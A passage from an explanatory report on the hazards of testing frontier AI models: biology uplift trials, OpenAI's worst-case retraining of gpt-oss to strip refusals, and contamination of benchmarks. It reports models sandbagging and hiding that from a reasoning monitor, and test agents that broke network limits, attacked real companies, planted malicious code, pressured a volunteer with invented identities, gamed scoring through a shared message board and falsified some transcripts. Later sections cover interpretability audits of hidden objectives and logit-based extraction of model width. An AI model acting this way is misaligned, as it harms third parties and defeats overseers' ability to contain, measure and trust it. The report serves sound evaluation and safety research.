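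The five tasks simulated building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The first was measuring small volumes of liquid, and the others included growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus commonly used in gene therapy. Participants got a goal and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. The main measure was whether they completed the three central tasks.

Of the 77 people with models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. More of the group with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

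The trial cannot rule out a sizeable effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they did not finish.

The completion rates are weak evidence of how a real attempt would go. Participants had easier work than an attacker would, because they didn't have to find materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate exercises, some of them simplified. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, get better at using models and choose newer ones. The comparison between the groups is more informative because both had the same advantages, but it applies only to models from mid-2025 and to the parts of the process that the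 trial included. The trial left out planning, which models might help with more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

Tests on a computer give much more alarming results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% on questions drawn partly from the VCT. A model can therefore improve someone's test answers much more than their laboratory work. OpenAI treats Astra as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but calls this a precaution and says that further laboratory studies could change its view.

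Human trials carry their own hazard because they give people practice in skills that could be misused. Hong and colleagues limited this hazard by using a harmless virus. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security reviewed the risks of publication before approving it.

### Building a dangerous model on purpose

Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI made the most dangerous version it could. Anyone would be able to download and retrain the released model's weights, so the ordinary model's refusals were a poor guide to the risk. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how they imitated a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing.

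The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it on biology questions with access to web search. On Gryphon's long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained model beat the experts' score of about 20%. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

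Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" danger level for biology. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. In SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1. A separate attempt to improve its hacking ability had little effect. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only slightly to existing biological risk, and released it.

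The study showed that a capable attacker could remove the model's refusals, and that one serious attempt to increase its ability in biology did not take it clearly past o3. It did not establish the maximum ability an attacker could reach, because the training data were limited, the tools were simple, and the team did not restore the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. OpenAI did not retrain the rival open models, so the comparison probably understated what attackers could already do with them. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying only on such comparisons, because small increases across a series of releases could add up to a dangerous level.

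Training the model produced weights that a thief could use immediately, because the refusals were gone and the specialist training was done. OpenAI did not release those weights and published only a general description of the method. External reviewers saw more, including transcripts and details of the retraining, during a review of several weeks. A theft would have added limited danger because the original gpt-oss became public anyway, so the thief would mainly have saved the cost of retraining it. Theft of such a version would be much more serious if the developer never released the original model.

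### Can outsiders check a secret test?

A developer that keeps its test questions secret could choose easy ones or grade the answers generously without outsiders knowing. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose STREAM, a standard for what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests so that outsiders can judge the results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three developers' reports with this standard.

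Readers can check Astra's virology score against another evaluator's result without seeing the questions. OpenAI reports 55.8%, or 63.1% if refusals count as correct, so the model refused about 7.3% of the questions. Excluding those gives 55.8 ÷ 92.7, or about 60%. SecureBio, which also excludes refusals, reported 57.8% for a pre-release version. The two results are close, but readers need both of OpenAI's percentages to compare them fairly.

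Agreement between two scores doesn't show that the questions are sound. While testing Astra, OpenAI found that some earlier versions of the model could work out how many correct answers a protein problem had, because a label in the test software included the words "single_true". OpenAI noticed this by reading transcripts. An outsider could not have found the fault from a score, so independent checks for faults like this require access to the test materials.

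Such access can produce real criticism. METR reviewed non-public material behind Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of the risks from automated AI research and publicly concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Under OpenAI's published contract terms, however, the company must approve what its evaluators publish, and it treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. A developer can keep the dangerous questions secret without controlling what reviewers may say, and the objection is therefore strongest where it holds the test and also has that control.

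### Do published tests still measure anything?

Once test questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then recall answers instead of working them out. This is called contamination. Suppose a model could answer 60% of a test unaided but has memorised a random quarter of it. Its score would be 25% + 0.75 × 60% = 70%. Memorising correct answers can only raise a score, so contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

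A low score on a public test can be reassuring only if the developer has not trained the model to fail it and the model is not hiding what it knows. Che and colleagues showed how easily knowledge can return after training meant to erase it. OpenAI now uses WMDP to study deliberate failure. Astra normally answers 84.8% of a sample of its questions correctly, and 68.9% when told to underperform. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes.

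Public questions can also help someone build a more dangerous model. Wallace and colleagues used WMDP's biology and chemistry questions as part of the training data for their retrained gpt-oss. They did not measure how much those questions contributed, and they attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and to web browsing. Li and colleagues' filtering before publication probably limited the harm, but it could not stop people from using the questions as training material.

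A private test can still end up in training data. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's system for excluding material from training failed repeatedly and that some evaluations leaked through. Private tests can also become too easy for models. Epoch AI found that models had quickly reached top scores on the publicly described biology tests. OpenAI suspects that the same is happening with the Gryphon questions and TroubleshootingBench, neither of which drew on public material, and is considering retiring both. Replacing them would require experts to write down more of what they know, and the old answer keys would remain just as useful to an attacker.

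## Tests in which the model acts on the outside world

In a test of hacking ability, the model itself can do damage, because the evaluator gives it a computer, tools and something to attack. This differs from a leaked answer key, which does no harm until someone uses it.

### Why hacking tests run with few safeguards

Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises. The evaluator hides a piece of data, the flag, in a simulated network called a cyber range, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. The result helps a developer decide which safeguards the model needs before release.

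Evaluators want to know what the model could do for a skilled attacker, so they try to recreate an attacker's conditions. Attackers use the internet to download tools and look up known weaknesses. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that exercises without controlled internet access can be too unrealistic to serve their purpose, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Evaluators also switch off the cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking. Some let the model reason for far longer than a customer could let it, and many repeat an exercise hundreds or thousands of times.

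Each of these choices makes a capable model harder to contain. Internet access lets the model reach real targets, and running it without classifiers removes a check that could block an attack on them. A model with more time can try riskier routes when the obvious ones fail, and thousands of repetitions give rare behaviour many chances to occur. Realistic details make it harder for the model to tell a real company from a fictional one. The remaining safeguards are the model's own safety training and whatever limits the evaluator has put on the network.

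### AISI's test with open internet access

AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges in 122 runs. Ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, went out of bounds, and the models took 19 unsanctioned actions in them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

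Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code and invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting it. GPT-5.6 Sol used real accounts and services that the task did not require, and OpenAI (2026) reports no sign that this affected anyone.

No agent escaped from its sandbox, the environment that isolated it from AISI's other systems. AISI had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. All its other evaluations already had finer network controls.

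General security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. A human reviewer had already rejected the malicious code. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the safety margin was narrow and depended on people being alert, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

### Irregular's faulty isolation

Irregular's exercises were supposed to run without an internet connection. On 29 July, the company told OpenAI that a misconfiguration had left them connected. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site through a basic weakness. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular had found no effect beyond that site's own data.

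Anthropic found similar breaches in Irregular's environment after reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, involving six runs:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
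- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it.
- An internal research model could not reach its assigned target and broke into an unrelated company's application.

A later search turned up a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

In every case, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access. The models' written reasoning often described the real systems as part of a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this explanation, calling the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the models' tendency to act as their developers intend.

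Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew that judgement. The company restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the preceding history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and regrets inferring so much about Claude's beliefs from what it wrote.

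The internal research model had stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real. In July, Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. When the company reran the episode, the model usually kept attacking.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's internal test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The test environment blocked direct internet access but let agents install software through a shared internal service. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

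The agents were supposed to work separately, but they turned the software service into a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attackers were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI first reported that their goal was to get the test's solutions, whereas METR concluded that it was mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents could already produce the right answers but wrongly predicted that the scorer would check how they had obtained them, so the attack gained them nothing.

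Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Of the tasks that came up on the message board, 93% were among those 198. The relative chance that a task came up was therefore

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a never-solved task as one that some model had solved. Impossibility may not be the direct cause. An agent that solves its task is finished, while a stuck one keeps going, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they reasoned.

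OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but those on call decided it could continue. After an outage in early July, the security team rebuilt the software service without understanding what the board was for, and agents soon made a new one. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

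### Why containment failed

| Test | Internet access | Scope | Tasks with no apparent solution | How testers found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open by design | Prompt named the target networks but set no rules for using the internet | Faulty prompts made some tasks look impossible within the rules | General security alert, up to three days later |
| Irregular, OpenAI's models | Open by mistake | Prompt stated that there was no internet | Not reported | Irregular informed OpenAI |
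| Irregular, Anthropic's models | Open by mistake | Prompt stated that there was no internet and set no limits on where to search | Some agents could not reach their target | Review of old transcripts, up to seven months later |
| OpenAI, internal | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Some agents recognised that the attack was out of scope | No model had ever solved 198 of 898 | Security alert, six days after the main breach |

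Unclear instructions and impossible tasks cannot explain all of this behavior. Some of AISI's agents went outside the exercise even though they had the information needed to solve it as intended, and some of OpenAI's joined the attack after noting that it was out of scope. Open internet access is a more complete explanation for the AISI and Irregular cases, because agents there could reach real targets without breaking through any barriers, whereas OpenAI's agents created their own access.

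AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI all acknowledge that live monitoring was missing or inadequate. This is the least excusable gap, because a monitor that only watches does not change the score on a hacking test, unlike a classifier that blocks hacking, which lowers it.

### Remedies and their cost in realism

**Network limits.** Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers who use the company's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to work without internet access by default. AISI will require a justification each time it allows access. A model without the internet can't fetch a missing tool or look up a weakness, so its score may understate what an attacker could do with it. Stored copies of web pages would let the model read about a tool or a weakness, but the test still wouldn't cover anything that requires a live service.

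At OpenAI, the agents got out through a supporting service, so cutting the direct connection would not have been enough. OpenAI is therefore adding a second, independent layer of network controls and isolating or replacing such services. Anthropic also asks testers to have the model try to escape before the main test, offline and under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. This barely reduces the realism of the main test, but it takes time and adds another exercise in which a dangerous model tries to break out.

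Anthropic now wants every prompt to list the permitted targets and actions, and to phrase limits as instructions. If a prompt says there is no internet access and someone misconfigures the network, that statement becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated. An instruction not to use the internet would still apply.

The evidence that explicit limits work is mixed. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no authorisation, but OpenAI's agents show that a model can recognise a limit and ignore it. AISI's technical report suggests that clearer instructions might have prevented its incident. The security expert Bruce Schneier agrees that a better prompt might have avoided that particular deception, but says in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* that no wording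 can rule out every misreading. Explicit limits also make the test less realistic, because a criminal would not tell the model to leave bystanders alone.

**Solvable tasks.** Anthropic asks testers to confirm that each challenge has a solution. Removing broken tasks doesn't make a test less realistic, but they are hard to identify. ExploitGym's developers did not intend to include impossible tasks, and METR points out that it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable. If OpenAI dropped all 198 never-solved tasks, the test would miss the advance OpenAI most needs to know about, because a new model able to solve 20 of them would score no better than one that could solve none.

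OpenAI is also training models to report a broken task or stop safely. This reduces the pressure to cheat, but if a model gives up readily, its test scores may understate what a persistent attacker could get it to do.

**Live monitoring.** OpenAI estimates that its current monitor, which examines a model's written reasoning and actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring changes the test only when it interrupts a run. But false alarms are likely because the actions in a legitimate hacking exercise look like attacks, so the monitor needs a list of allowed targets.

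Monitors can also be misled. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, but the monitors that review transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning misled them into treating the environment as simulated. METR found small falsifications by agents in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although OpenAI says that the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its monitors read. Anthropic and OpenAI both tested their monitors on incidents they already understood, so the results probably overstate how well the monitors would catch a new kind of breach.

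**Production safeguards.** After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this rate "can" fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the system prompt and surrounding software that customers get, though it may not always fall that far. This suggests that testing the model without that prompt and software contributed a great deal to the danger.

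Even a 100-fold fall in the share of agents that would attack an outside system may not be enough at the scale of these tests. If the share were 2% of 30,000 agents, the fall would cut their number from 600 to six, and even one may be too many if it can share what it finds.

Production safeguards also reduce a test's realism the most, because the score then measures the product rather than what a thief could do with the weights. A developer can measure both by testing ability with safeguards off in a closed environment and separately testing behaviour with the safeguards that customers get. Filters can hinder defenders too. According to The Record, usage restrictions blocked Hugging Face's forensic work, so it had to analyse the attack with an open model on its own machines.

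### What the counts can and cannot support

AISI found that Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. This gap is weaker evidence than it first appears that Mythos 5 is far more prone to this behaviour, because the runs were not independent. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused what earlier ones had left online. GPT-5.6 Sol did this too, with a credential left by another developer's agent. The usual margins of error would therefore be too narrow.

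The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence, because they averaged about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in 10% of its runs would have a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of completing nine runs without an incident.

Anthropic's original figure of six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, is not comparable with AISI's rate, because Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude might have found a way onto the internet, whereas AISI had opened the internet in all of its runs. Four of the six runs hit the same company. The first review missed the January incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them from outside cyber testing, and found nothing else as severe. METR found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in an initial scan of its own evaluations.

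Controlled experiments allow a fairer comparison between models. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If they are recognising tests, the improvement may not carry over to real systems.

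### Failed tests or useful warnings?

Critics see the incidents as plain failures of testing. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found AISI's result "entirely unsurprising" because the institute had combined open internet access with disabled classifiers. Schneier said OpenAI "screwed up really badly".

Others argue that the tests exposed a danger while there was still time to act. AISI says it exists to uncover exactly this behaviour. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an investigator of the OpenAI incident calls it a major warning shot. Despite his criticism, Schneier defends continued testing because attackers will use these models whether or not anyone has tested them.

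The warning was valuable because Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. But the testers deserve only limited credit for it, since their exercises measured hacking ability and they discovered the attacks on outsiders through traffic alerts and searches of old records. Anthropic's later simulations produced similar behaviour without exposing outsiders to it, although a simulation cannot show what a model would do to a target it knows to be real.

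OpenAI's main model was never going to reach customers, so holding back a release would not have protected Hugging Face. Companies need to contain such models from the moment they start training and testing them. METR has since called for independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Anthropic now says that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in.

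## Access to a model's internal workings

Anthropic misjudged its hacking incidents partly because it trusted what its models had written about their own reasoning. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings to explain its behaviour, can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own account.

### What an interpretability check uses

Interpretability checks use a model's activations, gradients and token scores. Each layer produces a list of activations for every token (a word or piece of a word). The last step turns the final layer's activations into a score for each possible next token, and these scores determine each token's probability. Gradients can indicate which parts of the input most affected an answer.

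The most convincing checks also change something inside the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Before the model answered "Austin", an internal pattern associated with Texas became active. When the researchers replaced that pattern with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The researchers could not have told from the original answer alone whether the model had worked out the state first or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. But tracing a single prompt this way takes a lot of human effort.

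Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for describing a model's activations in English. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the descriptions suggested 16% of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, though it never said so. The figure was 26% on a popular set of coding problems and below 1% in real conversations. Good behaviour in such tests may therefore not carry over to real use.

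Anthropic found that the descriptions sometimes invent details. Šekrst and Geld also object to the training goal, because a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does, much as an ISBN identifies a book without revealing the plot. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that signs that the model suspected a test became rarer when the test prompts were more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that something inside the model distinguishes tests from real use, but it may record how artificial the prompt looks rather than a belief about being tested. An auditor should therefore treat a description as a lead to check by other means, as Anthropic says it does.

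### The model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues asked four teams to investigate a model without telling them what was wrong with it. The model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. They all came from one objective, reward hacking, which means pursuing a high score in training instead of what the score is supposed to measure. The model had also been trained to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

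This shows that people can uncover an objective that a model has learned to hide, but not that they need internal access to do it, because the study also used unusual kinds of prompting. Anthropic says that when interpretability tools helped in earlier experiments with this model, they did so by leading the auditor back to the training data that had caused the problem. An external evaluator may never see those data, and a real flaw may not have such a clear source. The game also had no harmless models as decoys, so it could not measure false alarms, and the same people cannot play it again once they know the answer.

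Anthropic later repeated the exercise with an AI auditor that had no access to the training data. The auditor found the objective only 12% to 15% of the time with the new text descriptions, but less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. This is more direct evidence that internal access helps, because the auditor was tested with and without the descriptions.

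### How much internal access adds

Some apparent successes of interpretability come from models that would have revealed the problem if the auditor had asked. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate what interpretability reveals from what asking reveals. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it, using a hidden rule. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict its other decisions.

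| What the model says about its rule | Accuracy from decisions alone | With the model's explanation | With the best gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| Nothing reliable | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| A false rule | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |

When the model was truthful, asking it worked best. When it was silent or misleading, gradients improved accuracy by about four or five points, while the other internal tools gave no reliable benefit. With only three decisions to learn from, the advantage of gradients grew to about ten points. Zhong and colleagues found that gradients tracked which facts affected the decision, whereas most of the other tools mainly detected which facts were in the prompt. The other tools' poor results are discouraging because real flaws are seldom as simple as a rule about ten labelled facts.

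Sheshadri and colleagues used larger models and more realistic flaws. They gave 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Three tools that generated many varied prompts for the investigator raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. On the models that were easiest to audit, tools that examined a model's internal workings raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with stronger training against confession, these internal tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

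The investigator was part of the problem. In one case, an internal tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, which was directly relevant because the model was faking solutions to coding tests. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed it. A more capable auditor might get more from the same information.

The success of prompting may also depend on how readily the test models disclose their flaws. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that black-box audits succeeded much more often on models that readily stated their bias, with a correlation of 0.79. Prompting could therefore do worse on models that conceal their flaws well, and Sheshadri and colleagues' internal tools also did badly on such models.

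*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game that AISI ran with several partners. One team trained two models to sandbag, meaning to hide their ability by underperforming on tests, and three harmless models to look suspicious. A second team tried to tell them apart using prompts and probes (simple detectors that look for a pattern in activations). It classified only one of the five correctly and accused all three harmless models of sandbagging. Probes detected one of the sandbaggers across many tasks, but they also reacted to harmless quirks, such as double negatives, that the first team had added as decoys.

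The second team got two of the five right once it could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored both sandbaggers' full ability, although it sometimes improved the harmless models too. Five models are too few to estimate a success rate. Still, the result supports giving evaluators fine-tuning access, which Charnock and colleagues include in AL2, before access to full activations, which they reserve for AL3. An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be needs to know its full score more than whether it was sandbagging.

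None of these studies measures the chance of finding a flaw in a real audit, but the gains they report are mostly smaller than the 0.3 assumed in the earlier example of when deeper access is worthwhile. If the gain is 0.1, about what Anthropic's auditor got, the highest acceptable added risk of a leak falls from 1.5 percentage points to 0.5 (0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005).

### Why token scores reveal a model's size

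Internal values can also reveal how a developer built a model. Even token scores, which come from the last step, reveal the model's width (the number of values representing its state at each token). Width is a clue to the model's total size, which many developers keep secret.

Call the width d. At the last step, the model has a hidden vector h, a list of d numbers. It multiplies h by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for each token in its vocabulary, to get the list of scores s:

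s = Wh

A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, whereas d is usually a few thousand. Every list of scores is a weighted sum of the d columns of W, so the lists span at most d dimensions, however many someone collects.

Suppose a toy model has five tokens and d = 2. The table gives its scores for three prompts.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt A, h = (1, 2) | Prompt B, h = (3, 1) | Prompt C, h = (2, −1) |
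|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| bird | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| cow | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 3 |

In every row, the score for prompt C is the score for B minus the score for A. Prompt C adds no new direction, and no other prompt would either, because every pair of numbers is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). Someone who saw only the scores could tell that five numbers vary in only two independent ways and conclude that d is 2.

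The scores give a lower bound on d, which equals d if W and the hidden vectors use all the available dimensions, as they nearly always do in real models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) measured the width to within one of its true value on five of six open models. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

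Carlini and colleagues then applied the idea to commercial models through the interface ordinary customers used. They found that OpenAI's ada and babbage models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and recovered a mathematically equivalent form of the whole matrix W for both for under $20. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost less than $2,000. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) separately estimated that width at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

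Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's approval before extracting its parameters and deleted the data afterwards. They warned every provider they knew to be vulnerable, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. An evaluator who gets fuller token scores than customers do could therefore learn things that those changes were meant to hide. An evaluator with raw activations could find the model's width just by counting the values in one activation vector.

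The harm from this leak is probably modest. The matrix is a small part of a model and can't run on its own, and its size interests a competitor more than a criminal. In Bostrom's terms, the leak is mainly an intellectual property hazard, though Carlini and colleagues worry that later attacks could recover more. Finlayson and colleagues show that the same property can also reveal some kinds of unannounced changes to a model and identify which model produced a given output. A provider that hides all token scores therefore makes some auditing checks harder too. One compromise is to run the check on the developer's servers and return only a summary.

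Internal access creates a second hazard, because knowing where a safeguard operates inside a model can help someone who holds the weights remove it. Someone who stole the weights could also remove the safeguard by retraining the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so the knowledge would mostly save time.

### Should researchers publish what they find?

The third hazard is that what researchers learn about models in general may help people build more powerful ones. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) sets out the arguments for and against publishing.

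Their case for publishing is that alignment is probably hard and needs many people who can build on each other's work. Publication also brings in newcomers, exposes mistakes and gives researchers a reason to be careful. Against this, they describe three ways in which interpretability could speed up capability research:

- A finding might directly make models more capable. They knew of no attempt to make a model more interpretable that had done so.
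- A finding might inspire someone else's improvement. Two papers on new model designs had cited Anthropic's work on induction heads, parts of a model that help it pick up patterns from its prompt.
- Better tools might help developers see sooner whether a change to a model has worked.

They also warn that developers could train models to pass published tests for deception, leaving forms of deception that the tests don't cover. Nobody can unpublish a finding, so a few very important ones could do most of the good or harm.

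Hobbhahn and Chan recommend deciding case by case how widely to share findings. Researchers would first show a small trusted group any fundamental insight into how models work, and publish low-risk work widely. Hobbhahn and Chan consider methods for detecting something inside a model less risky than such insights, and further examples of a known mechanism less risky still. But they expect the findings most useful for safety to be the most useful for capabilities as well. If so, the research may have had little effect on capabilities up to 2023 only because its tools were still weak.

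The researchers they consulted disagreed. Neel Nanda thought it was worth asking whether a finding would directly help someone improve models, but he considered indirect effects too hard to predict and found worrying about them paralysing. Stephen Casper pointed out that making a model more interpretable often makes it less capable, and suggested that work too dangerous to publish may often not be worth doing. Nate Soares thought that researchers should ideally share findings freely among themselves, keep them from the wider world, and promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

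In the comments, one reader argued that far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, so publishing must help interpretability more. Another replied that capabilities researchers can also use interpretability ideas, and that they are more numerous and have stronger incentives to do so. A third quoted an argument that tools improve when thousands of people use them, so secrecy would do more harm than if the field needed only one brilliant insight.

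Later evidence supports the claim that findings can inspire new designs. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, say that induction heads directly influenced Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design behind most language models. Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, says that studying attention, a central part of the transformer, led to many fundamental improvements, though some of that work was informal analysis.

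The size of the effect is much less clear. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023) concluded that H3 and Hyena, the two designs that had worried Hobbhahn and Chan, would probably not bring advanced AI much closer. Orgad and colleagues cite a study that found most papers citing interpretability work don't credit it with changing how anyone builds, trains or tests models. They complain that the field has too little practical effect, and want researchers to aim for better performance as well as safety. If researchers follow that advice, the field's record so far will be a poor guide to the risk.

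On this evidence, a general policy of secrecy would be hard to justify. It would certainly slow safety research, but it is uncertain what capability gains it would prevent, and developers might make many of them anyway. Hobbhahn and Chan's narrower proposal is more reasonable, because a short delay for a rare insight into model design would do little harm. But it depends on researchers recognising such an insight in advance, and Anthropic's researchers probably did not anticipate Mamba when they wrote about induction heads.

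### Closed and open models

Giving an evaluator access to a closed model and publishing a general method require different precautions. An evaluator who examines a closed model learns facts about it, such as its width, and could leak them even if the method used stays secret. The developer can limit who receives these facts and what those people may take away. A published general method works on any suitable model whose weights the user holds, and nobody can control its use after publication, even if all audit data stays confidential.

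Most of the first risk doesn't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Anyone can already study their design and look for their safeguards, so an evaluator reveals no internal values that others couldn't get. But publishing methods is riskier for these models, because a reader who learns how to find and remove a safeguard can try it the same day.

Open-weight models also let evaluators develop these checks without exposing anyone's secrets. Sheshadri and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues, and Taylor and colleagues all used such models. An evaluator can find out which tools work on them, then ask the developer of a closed model only for the values those tools need. The evidence from *Pando* suggests that these might include gradients but not every activation. Results from open-weight models may not transfer to a much larger closed model, so someone would still have to test the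 tools there.

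## How published red-teaming spreads attacks

Red-teaming produces working attacks, and many of them are text that anyone can copy. The two main types are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email.

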